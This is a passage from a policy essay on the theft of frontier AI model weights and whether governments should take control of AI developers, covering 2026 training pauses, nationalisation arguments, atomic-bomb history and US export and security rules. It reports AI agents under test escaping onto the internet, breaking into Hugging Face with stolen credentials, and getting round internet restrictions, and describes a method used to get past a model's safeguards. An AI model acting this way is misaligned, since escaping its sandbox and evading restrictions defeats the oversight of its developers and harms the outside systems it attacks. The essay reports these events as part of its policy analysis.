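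The model leaves out several factors that matter in practice. It has a single race with one winner, whereas developers release new AI systems every few months. Precautions in the model only slow a team down, although a reliable system may also sell better. Only the winner in the model can cause a disaster, but a thief with a dangerous system could cause one from second place.

### The pauses of 2026

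In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. CSIS says they combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws to complete the test. OpenAI then paused for two weeks some of its latest models' reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful behaviour. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

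OpenAI paused training again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), a Press Trust of India story, reports that an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

These pauses show that leading companies will sometimes give up time for safety while competing hard, but not that the lead over China was the reason. Both companies were responding to failures of their own systems, which they would have had commercial and legal reasons to fix anyway. They were also much closer rivals to each other than China was to either. The racing model, read strictly, predicts that two companies so close together would take very few precautions, so the pauses are some evidence against it. But the pauses overlapped in August,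 so neither company can have fallen far behind the other as a result.

OpenAI's two-week pause in August was also short compared with the seven-month lead, and it stopped only part of the company's training. The September incident suggests that two weeks was not enough to solve the problem. Nobody has yet seen a leading developer use several months of its lead to work on safety, as the company in the 2024 scenario planned to do.

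If a theft left China two months behind, the same two-week pause would use up nearly a quarter of the lead. The company would be deciding whether to pause while a rival ran a copy of its model, which might have the same faults that had made the company want to pause.

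## Why theft pushes governments towards control, and whether it should

A company that discovers the theft of its best model has to decide how to protect the next one, whether to keep training, and how much to tell the public. Its government may not want to leave those decisions to the company. Some writers predict that theft will lead governments to take increasing control of AI development, perhaps until the state runs a single national project. Whether governments should do so is a separate question.

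### The degrees of state control

State control means any binding government power over how a developer secures, builds or releases its models. The table lists the degrees of control from weakest to strongest.

| Degree | What the government does | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | Publishes security standards and offers advice and testing | Whether to follow them |
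| Binding security rules and audits | Sets a minimum level of security, inspects the company and punishes failures | How to meet the rules, and everything about its models |
| Government staff inside the company | Places security or intelligence officers in the company's offices and data centres | Its research and business, with officials watching |
| Licensing and export control of weights | Can refuse permission to train or release a model, or to send its weights abroad | Which models to propose and how to build them |
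| Directed production | Orders the company to put government work first or to hand over chips for it | The rest of its work |
| Joint project | Pools several companies' researchers and computers, and sets their goals | Its civilian products |
| Nationalisation | Owns or directly runs the development project | Nothing |

Voluntary standards are only a starting point, since a company can ignore them. The order of the others is approximate, because a licensing office that rejected most applications could restrict a company more than an order to do some government work would. A government can also use several of these powers at once.

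*Certified Safe* proposes a licensing system modelled on how the US aviation regulator approves new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before starting a training run above a certain size, and the regulator would check the developer's security before granting it. They would then agree on what the developer must show about the model before releasing it. A regulator that looked only at finished products would act too late to prevent theft, because a spy can steal a model during training or while the company is using it internally. The regulator would also need good security, since it would hold details of every frontier model in the country.

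Governments have long directed production in other industries. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, points out that the US government used such powers to redirect medical supplies during the Covid pandemic, and that AI companies now resemble heavy industry in the land, power and machinery they control. A government could fairly easily order a company to hand over computing time, but it could not get good research ideas that way.

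A government can also control an AI company without owning it. The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the important questions are who holds a model, who may use it and who decides on its release. A government could settle all three by law or contract and leave the company's shares with private investors.

### Whether theft will move governments up the scale

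In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of government control. In "The Project", part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expects that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive". He expects frightening demonstrations of AI's abilities to alarm Washington, and thinks the discovery of Chinese spies in American AI companies is fairly likely to be a major part of the trigger.

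Aschenbrenner also predicted that key breakthroughs towards AGI would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period ended in June 2026. The American accusations of distillation since then are a separate matter from leaked breakthroughs, and no public evidence settles whether the breakthroughs leaked as he predicted.

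He suggests that his project could avoid nationalisation through a relationship like the one the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or through a joint venture in which AI companies agree, under some pressure, to merge their efforts. A few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Gladstone AI, shares his fear of espionage and says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American developers, but it warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. By then, a US commission on relations with China had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

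The research group Convergence Analysis thinks a single project is unlikely. American policymakers have favoured private competition for decades, and the AI work of companies such as Google and Meta, each worth more than a trillion dollars, is closely tied to the rest of their business. In *Soft Nationalization*, Convergence Analysis predicts that Washington will add powers gradually as its worries grow, and will turn to full nationalisation only as a last resort. It describes thirteen groups of such powers, from monitoring daily operations to buying shares.

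A commenter objected that a government sufficiently worried about superintelligence would get around the legal and economic obstacles. Convergence replied that the government could get what it most wants, such as control over military uses and over China's access, with little or no ownership. Convergence and Aschenbrenner both expect private companies to survive in some form, and differ mainly on whether the companies will have to merge.

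Theft of weights plays a small part in the other forecasts. Convergence imagines three crises: China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of top researchers with huge salaries, China develops swarms of autonomous drones, and a biotech start-up finds a way to design targeted viruses. Only the start-up is nationalised. The Cairo Review lists four events that could bring tighter American control: a model with dangerous new abilities, a major development that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. A theft could cause such a shock, but the essay does not list theft separately.

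Earlier losses of military technology support the milder forecast. In 1944, American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Union, which kept them and built a close copy, the Tu-4. The Soviet Union had obtained a complete working machine, as a thief of weights would, yet the United States did not nationalise Boeing. In the years after hackers stole data on stealth fighters from American defence companies, the US government tightened the security rules in its contracts. Convergence cites one of those rules as an example of what the government could require from AI companies.

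A known theft would therefore probably lead first to binding security rules and government staff at the developer. Officials might go further if they thought the stolen model could change the military balance within months, which a copied bomber could not do. But there is no such pressure unless somebody discovers the theft. If the evidence came from a secret source, Washington might also keep its response secret, and the public would have no reason to demand more.

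### The case for a takeover

The case for a takeover to prevent theft comes down to five premises:

1. The weights of the best models matter to national security.
2. A company bears only part of the loss from a theft, so it spends too little on preventing one.
3. Companies cannot reach SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states, by themselves.
4. The government can supply what they lack.
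5. Ownership or close control does this better than rules and assistance.

**The weights matter to national security.** A few months' lead can matter a great deal in a crisis, especially with a model that is very good at hacking or AI research, even though models are soon out of date and China's are only about seven months behind. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. According to The Cairo Review, he said he recommends his company's chips to his family but does not recommend atomic bombs to anybody. The national security argument is convincing for a handful of models, most of them unreleased, but it does not justify government control of everything an AI company sells.

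**Companies spend too little on security.** As an invented example, suppose a theft would cost the company $3 billion and the rest of the country $12 billion, and better security would cut the chance of theft from 40 to 10 per cent. The security is worth $0.9 billion to the company and $4.5 billion to the country as a whole. If it costs $2 billion, the company will not buy it, although doing so would leave the country $2.5 billion better off.

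AI companies do have a lot to lose from theft, because their valuations, some near a trillion dollars, depend on staying ahead. But a company that spends heavily on security while its domestic rivals do not may lose its lead to them instead. The usual remedies are rules that bind every competitor, public money, or making companies pay for the damage they cause, none of which requires government ownership.

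**Companies cannot reach SL5 alone.** A company cannot buy the legal power to investigate an employee who may be working for a foreign state, or the intelligence that would raise the suspicion. The claim is therefore fairly secure for SL5, but it does not excuse a company that has not reached SL3. OpenAI and Anthropic were still at or just below SL3 in December 2026 and could presumably afford to do much more, so they may simply not have tried hard enough.

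**The government can supply what AI companies lack.** Gekker and colleagues want it to share classified threat intelligence with the companies and to adapt its personnel vetting for people who work with sensitive models. Both would be useful even though the American government has often failed to protect its own secrets. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had stolen records of about 21.5 million people, most of whom had applied for background checks. In 2016 and 2017 an unknown group published hacking tools it had taken from the NSA. These failures are a better argument against giving the government control of everything than against this kind of help.

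**Ownership or close control works better.** The first four premises support a government that sets strict rules, pays for some of the security and lends its specialists. Only this fifth one supports a takeover. Aschenbrenner writes that "security alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project". The measures he has in mind are extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms and government protection for data centres. But a government could require or provide all of these at a private company, as it already does at companies that make secret weapons. The top ten priorities in Gekker and colleagues' survey include partnerships between government and industry, but not public ownership.

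The best argument for the fifth premise is Aschenbrenner's claim that ordinary regulation could not keep up if AI began to improve itself and the situation changed every week. He imagines officials considering a three-month delay because of doubtful safety results when they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A regulator that needed a year to write a rule would be useless then. However, the government could prepare emergency powers to halt a training run or isolate a data centre, and place staff in the company to advise on using them. Whether that would be enough depends on how suddenly AI improves and whether the company cooperates.

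Situational Awareness also argues that no chief executive should command what could be the most powerful weapon in the world. That is a serious reason for public control, but it applies whether or not anyone steals the weights. Theft makes it easier to win political support for a government takeover, but it strengthens the case for one much less once strict rules and government help are in place.

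### One project or several targets

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from the research organisation Forethought, examines what would happen if Western governments merged all AGI development. It argues that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but that nobody should be very confident either way.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. For example, if three companies each have a 20 per cent chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, and the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 49 per cent. A merged project with a 40 per cent chance of theft, twice that of any one company, would still be safer than the three together. This assumes that all three models are worth stealing. If only one company is far ahead, weak security at the others matters much less.

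But a merged project would also be a more valuable target. Forethought expects it to attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences are ready. A very large project could have more weak points than several small ones, because larger projects have more people and buildings to protect.

The risk from insiders depends heavily on how many people have access. Dean assumes that about 0.5 per cent of the people with access to an American company's most important secrets are passing information to China, which he says is roughly the proportion of spies among the 1,000 most important employees of the Manhattan Project. At that rate, if each person is an independent risk, the chance of at least one spy is 39 per cent in a group of 100, 63 per cent in a group of 200 and over 99 per cent in a group of 1,000. Three companies with 200 such people each would have a 95 per cent chance of at least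 one spy between them. Merging them would increase the danger if 1,000 people then had access and greatly reduce it if only 100 did, whoever owned the project.

Forethought thinks the government could secure several projects, either by providing the protection or by requiring it. It also thinks a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and the motive to attack a harder target. That seems right, and it weakens the case for merging projects mainly to keep weights from China. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that even a centralized project prepare detailed plans for the theft of its weights.

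### Slower research

Pooling the companies' chips would let a national project train larger models, but Forethought expects more bureaucracy and perhaps fewer new ideas, since the companies would no longer compete. It does not know which effect would be larger.

A takeover could easily reduce the American lead by more than the theft it was meant to prevent. In the earlier main example, theft took five months off a seven-month lead. If a takeover removed a 50 per cent chance of such a theft, it would save two and a half months of the lead on average. A takeover that interrupted research for longer than that would leave the United States with a smaller lead. This calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, which might still justify the delay.

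Some researchers would also refuse to work under these conditions. Aschenbrenner accepts that his project would limit their freedom to leave, and strict vetting would exclude many foreigners. In Convergence's first imagined crisis, American researchers take highly paid jobs in rival countries. A clumsy government takeover could also drive researchers abroad, and they would know the developer's research secrets.

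Forethought mentions that China might respond to an American merger by centralising its own research and trying harder to steal the weights. It also mentions that if Washington had created the project to beat China, its leaders could find it politically harder to pause when a model seemed dangerous.

### Concentrated power

Forethought's main objection is that a single project would give too much power to whoever controlled it. Today, if a company misuses its models, its rivals have the expertise to notice and a commercial interest in exposing it. Competition also gives each company a reason to sell its best models instead of keeping them. A single project would lose these checks and be closer to the president. A small group could then more easily train the project's AI systems to be secretly loyal to it, or use them to seize power permanently.

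Aschenbrenner thinks private companies are the greater danger, because a chief executive with superintelligence might overthrow the government. He points out that the American armed forces already have the means to seize power, and that courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders prevent it. He adds that nobody tries to limit the government's nuclear power by giving private companies nuclear weapons.

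The institutions that check governments are a good reason not to leave control of frontier AI to companies alone, but they depend partly on people who can refuse orders. A president who wants to misuse an army needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, but might need far fewer people to misuse a large number of obedient AI systems. Those institutions would still be useful, but they might not be enough.

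A coalition of governments could also lead AGI development, instead of private companies or one national government. In a second note, *AGI and World Government*, Forethought prefers that a coalition of democratic governments lead the first AGI project under a temporary arrangement, though it holds these views weakly. Forethought also suggests that a central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, after which competing companies would adapt the models and sell access to them. That would spread power more widely, but giving each company its own copy of the weights would bring back the risk of theft, so the companies would have to work on the project's computers.

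### What officials and company leaders wanted in 2026

By late 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies were asking for more government control, mainly because they feared losing control of AI rather than because of theft. On 30 November Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article carried by Ya Libnan, reports that he also wanted the government to have the power to block training and releases, which would amount to licensing. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence.

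David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. He argued that the largest developers can afford the fixed costs but the many companies that make small custom models cannot. This is a fair objection to broad rules, but it has less force against rules for preventing theft, which would need to cover only the few companies whose models a foreign state would most want to steal.

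Support for public ownership also grew, for other reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own 50 per cent of AI companies. Sacks opposed the proposal, while President Trump hinted that he liked the idea of government stakes, according to Fortune (2026). Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said that people who wanted to nationalise the leading developers had the momentum. Fortune (2026) linked that pressure to job losses in the technology industry. Altman said that nationalisation "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", Futurism reported.

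Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into democratically controlled national laboratories if investors lose faith in them. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) objects to leaving such a dangerous technology in the hands of a few very rich men. By contrast, the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that every major technological revolution brings similar demands for central control.

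These arguments for ownership are about profits, jobs and private power. Neuberger and Rosen, the former officials whose warnings about theft Gupta reported in December, asked only for stricter requirements and government help. A theft could unite the two groups, because it would give people who already favour public ownership a new argument, based on a danger that also worries their opponents.

### The atomic bomb as a test

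The Manhattan Project shows that government control does not always prevent theft. The US Army ran it from 1942, with guarded sites, censored mail and strict limits on what each worker could know. Even so, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass all passed secrets to the Soviet Union from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of an American one. Nobody knows how many spies a private project would have had, so this does not show that military control was useless.

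Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme vary. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy put it at 18 months or more. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that without the stolen information the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. The historian Alex Wellerstein has stressed that the programme was short of uranium, a problem that better designs could not have solved.

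The first Soviet nuclear test came about four years after the first American one. If espionage saved between 18 months and three years, it cut the American lead by roughly a quarter to two-fifths. The theft of weights in the main example cuts the lead by about 70 per cent. The larger cut is plausible because a thief can run a stolen model on chips it already has, whereas the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium and build reactors.

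The United States tightened its secrecy rules after learning of a smaller leak. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with documents about a spy ring in Canada. The news became public in February 1946, while Congress was debating a bill on who should control atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, told senators that the British physicist Alan Nunn May had given Soviet agents information about the project.

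Senators then made the bill much stricter. They renamed its "Dissemination of Information" section "Control of Information". The resulting Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of "restricted data", which covered almost everything about making atomic weapons and nuclear fuel unless the government chose to release it. The act allowed the death penalty for passing on such data with intent to harm the United States. It also largely ended atomic cooperation with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

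But the government's takeover of atomic energy began before the spy scandal, so the scandal did not cause it. The government had run the project from the start, and the original bill of December 1945 gave it ownership of nuclear fuel and the plants that produced it. After the scandal, Congress still put a civilian commission in charge instead of the army. The Gouzenko affair is therefore good evidence that theft leads to secrecy, but much weaker evidence that it leads to nationalisation.

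The new rules also came too late for the most important secrets. Fuchs and Hall had already passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and American officials did not identify Fuchs until 1949, with the help of decoded Soviet messages. Similarly, a government that took over AI development after a theft could protect the next model but not the stolen one.

Congress loosened state control in 1954, a few years after the Soviet test and Fuchs's confession, by allowing private companies to own nuclear reactors. Aschenbrenner likewise expects private companies to develop most civilian uses of superintelligence once the dangerous early period has passed. But that could take a long time, and AI companies, unlike the nuclear industry in 1946, already have millions of customers.

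### Whether a thief's government faces the same pressure

A state that steals a model has its own reasons to tighten control at home. If China's intelligence service stole an American model, the government would own the copy from the start and could use it in secret without involving China's AI companies. But if it wanted their engineers to improve the model, it would have to tell some of them about the theft and keep them from talking about it. The Soviet leadership dealt with a similar problem by running its atomic bomb project under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of Stalin's security apparatus, and showing the stolen information to only a few scientists.

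The thief has less reason to fear a second theft. The United States would gain little by stealing back its own model, although it might want a version that China had greatly improved. Dean thinks Chinese developers have little reason to keep their methods secret while they are behind and publish most of their work. In his forecast, they become much more secretive after the theft, when they are close to the leader and more worried about sabotage.

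China also has less need to nationalise its companies. The Cairo Review describes a system of "state steering", in which the government influences private developers through licences, public contracts, data rules and access to compute. A takeover could drive away the talent and destroy the commercial incentives that made those developers useful. The essay predicts that Beijing would consider harder measures if a developer became indispensable but resisted guidance, if there were a serious accident or a crisis over Taiwan, or if the state lost control of the companies' compute. Beijing might also do so if American developers reached a dangerous new level of capability while China still depended on private companies with different priorities.

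If Beijing stole a model far better than anything made in China, officials might decide that Chinese companies were not good enough and bring the most important work under closer state control. They would also depend less on those companies, because the state would have the best model in the country. If the stolen model were only slightly better, officials would have little reason to disturb a system that was keeping up.

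Each government may also mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already see Anthropic engineers' presence at the NSA as proof that Washington will put national security above the companies' principles, while American analysts often regard Chinese developers as effectively nationalised. If Washington took over a company to protect its next model, Beijing could interpret this as the start of a weapons programme and centralise its own research. American officials could then cite the Chinese project as proof that the takeover had been necessary.

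## What governments have done about it so far

By December 2026 no government had nationalised a frontier developer or merged several into one project. The US government had mostly asked companies to cooperate voluntarily, though it put two of Anthropic's models under export control for about three weeks from 12 June 2026. Three American states and the European Union had passed binding security rules. China had strict controls over its developers, but had adopted most of them to control information.

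| Degree of state control | Measure | Status in December 2026 | Did fear of theft drive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | US order and memorandum of June 2026 | In force | Partly, though the main cause was AI's hacking ability |
| Voluntary standards | White House accord of September 2026 | Signed, but nobody can enforce it | Little |
| Binding security rules | California's SB 53 | In force | Partly, as one danger among several |
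| Binding security rules | New York and Illinois laws | Start on 1 January 2027 | Partly |
| Binding security rules | EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Partly |
| Export control | US rule on closed weights, January 2025 | Commerce withdrew it in May 2025 | Largely, as part of keeping weights from rivals |
| Export control | US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Commerce withdrew it after about three weeks | Apparently not |
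| Licensing | China's checks on public AI services | In force | No |
| Directed production | US reporting duty of 2023 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Partly |
| Part-ownership | China's small stakes in units of ByteDance and Alibaba | In force | No |

### Closed weights as a controlled export

President Biden's administration introduced the first two American measures on weight security, and neither lasted long under his successor. In October 2023 Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report to the government who held the weights and how they protected them. The order did not require developers to improve their security. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

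A week before that, Biden's Commerce Department had published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule mainly limited exports of chips, but it also put model weights under export control for the first time. The weight controls covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, roughly five times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4. A company needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with exemptions for firms based in the United States and 18 allied countries. The rule left out open-weight models and closed models less capable than the best open-weight ones, since a foreign state would gain little from those.

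The department worried that anyone who obtained a model's weights could copy them and send them anywhere immediately. But an export rule controls what companies may do, so it could not directly stop a spy from stealing weights. It might have made theft harder indirectly, by keeping copies out of poorly guarded data centres abroad. Even so, no other American measure has been aimed so clearly at keeping weights away from foreign states.

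On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with the dozens of countries it placed in a second tier. Nvidia had campaigned against the rule. The debate was almost entirely about chip sales, but the withdrawal also covered the control on model weights.

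### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models pass the same training threshold. Each must publish a safety framework, including how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework. But the law sets no minimum level of security, so a company that promised only modest protection and provided it would comply.

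The law's reporting rule has a larger gap, because a developer has to report the theft of its weights only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the company might not have to report the theft under that rule.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed counted the theft of weights as a reportable incident if the theft showed an increased risk of very serious harm. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. Lohn called the security requirements in both laws abstract.

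Illinois comes closest to imposing a duty to prevent theft. According to Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, the state's governor signed a law on 6 July 2026 that requires large developers to adopt safeguards to protect model weights from theft, tampering and unauthorised access. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A foreign state might still find it easy to steal model weights from a company that complied with all three laws. The federal government may also challenge the laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to fight state AI laws in court.

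### Voluntary help from Washington

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 led the Trump administration to reconsider its hands-off policy and draft an executive order. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the draft would have asked developers to share their most capable models with the government for up to 90 days before release. The president pulled the order on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hinder American companies in their competition with Chinese models.

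The final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, came out on 2 June and cut the period to 30 days. It says American policy is to protect intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but its main provisions are about hacking. The NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on secret tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government early access and help choose which trusted partners get the model first. The order says that nothing in the section containing these provisions authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

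The order's only rules for securing models cover the copies or access that the government receives. Developers can attach conditions on cybersecurity and insider risk. This is sensible, because each new place where people can use an unreleased model gives a spy another target, but it doesn't protect the weights on the company's own servers.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the armed forces and intelligence agencies, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the NSA and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. The agencies may share threat intelligence, help vet staff, strengthen data centres and fund security research that companies cannot do alone. They may also give developers technical support like that given to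 weapons makers.

RAND's experts, Gekker and colleagues, and former officials such as Rosen had asked for much of this. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that the memorandum has two aims, protection against foreign theft and faster use of AI by the agencies. Its main weakness is that it relies on companies being "willing". A company can take the intelligence and refuse the expensive changes, and the memorandum sets no security level for developers to reach.

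The memorandum is stricter about the government's own access. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. These provisions come from the administration's dispute with Anthropic over military use, not from fear of theft.

### The letter to Anthropic

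On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards. The letter required a licence before the company could export or transfer either model or let any foreign person use it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mondaq's *License To Model* reports that the government gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

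The government had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the method as asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic said this had uncovered only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the letter gave no details. But nothing in the public record suggests that anyone had stolen the weights, or that the government thought so.

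The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, in which it privately tells a company that it needs a licence for something that normally requires none. Just Security notes that the department had often used such letters to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Applying one to a model was new. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that the law governs transfers of sensitive technology, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick extended it to people who use a model without receiving it.

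The legal basis was also doubtful. The Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the letter cited a regulation about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet barred people from every foreign country. It adds that the letter did not specify which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The letter also relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Anthropic could have argued that export law exempts widely distributed software, but that argument would have had a weakness, because although hundreds of millions of people could use the company's models, none had received the weights.

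According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. With a standing rule like the one of January 2025, companies would at least have known in advance what the government controlled.

Commerce first restored access for a small group of American cybersecurity companies, then lifted the controls completely after about three weeks. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included proactive work on security. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick said his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" of the two models. In export law, diversion means that goods reach someone who should not have them. That could happen through theft, or through use by a foreign customer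 who gets around the safeguards.

Some observers thought the June order was politically motivated. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the president had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from a military contract. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he could not tell whether the June order was an attack on one company or extreme caution about national security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

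The order might even have helped China obtain American research secrets. The AI critic Gary Marcus warned that it would persuade Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China.

The best-known threat to use the Defense Production Act against an AI developer also came during the February quarrel. American press reports at the time said Pentagon officials had warned that they might invoke the act to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use. This would have given the government control over how its own forces could use a model, but the dispute did not involve protecting the weights.

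### Approval without a licensing law

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. The administration approved a wider release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now need permission in practice, whatever the June order says, because they saw what happened to Anthropic.

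The think tank opposes the administration, but OpenAI's statement supports its account. The delay shows that the government can hold back a model without a law, though one delay of less than two weeks is not enough to establish a general licensing system. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The think tank's Adam Conner wrote in Lawfare in mid-October that it was still secret (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers or whether it addresses protecting weights.

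On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an external auditor and create a board committee. The president called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. It followed a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Its main purpose was to keep companies in control of their own models, but an auditor checking for loss of control might also find weaknesses that a thief could use.

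Gizmodo reported that on 4 October the president chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton's agencies have intelligence about foreign spies that AI companies lack, so the force could help prevent theft. But creating the force does not by itself give the government new power over a company's security.

### Congress and the case for binding rules

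Members of Congress have mostly asked questions and proposed bills. The day after the accord, Khanna sent his letters about attempted thefts to five companies, but as a member of the minority party he could not force them to answer. The annual defence act of December 2025 goes further by requiring the Pentagon to write security rules for its suppliers, covering model weights and the risk of theft. The rules apply only to AI that the Pentagon buys, which may not include a developer's best internal model.

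Senators introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April 2026. Lohn discussed it as a measure against distillation, and was unsure whether the laws on computer intrusion, copyright or economic espionage already forbid distillation. He thought the bill might be weaker than its title suggests, but could help make distillation clearly illegal. Stealing weights is already a crime, so the difficulty there is catching the thief.

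Prosecutors have had more success with insiders who take research secrets. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage. According to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Ding was the first person convicted of AI-related economic espionage. Much of what he took concerned Google's AI chips. A prison sentence may deter other employees, but it has little effect on a foreign officer who never enters the United States.

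Lohn made the clearest case for binding security rules when he testified in April. He wanted a federal law more specific than the ones in California and New York, and suggested applying it to companies above a revenue threshold like California's $500 million. Companies that large can afford to comply, but not all of them could afford to stop a state. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend $50 million a year if it put a tenth of that into security, while a top-priority state operation might spend $1 billion.

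If Congress would not pass a law, Lohn suggested that CISA order the companies to improve their security, or at least to report breaches, though he said only that this "may be possible". He compared such an order to those the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has given pipeline and rail companies under both Biden and Trump. But the TSA has a clear legal power to issue them, whereas CISA's binding directives normally apply only to federal agencies. CISA had also lost many of its staff.

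Lohn also proposed making security a condition of government support. AI companies want land, energy, loans and relief from regulation, and he thought taxpayers should first get assurances that China will not enjoy the benefits. This might be easier to pass than a general rule, since a company could avoid the condition by refusing the support. It would work best on the companies that build the largest data centres, which also have the models most worth stealing.

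Toner, who leads the Georgetown centre where Lohn works and once sat on OpenAI's board, wanted Congress to expand companies' voluntary cooperation with the NSA, press them to improve their security, and remove legal obstacles. Companies' lawyers advise them to limit what they tell one another about attacks, for fear of breaking competition law, and state employment laws may discourage them from vetting and monitoring staff closely. She also suggested using the Defense Production Act to make companies share information through secure channels, much as Biden had done, but she did not ask for a binding security standard.

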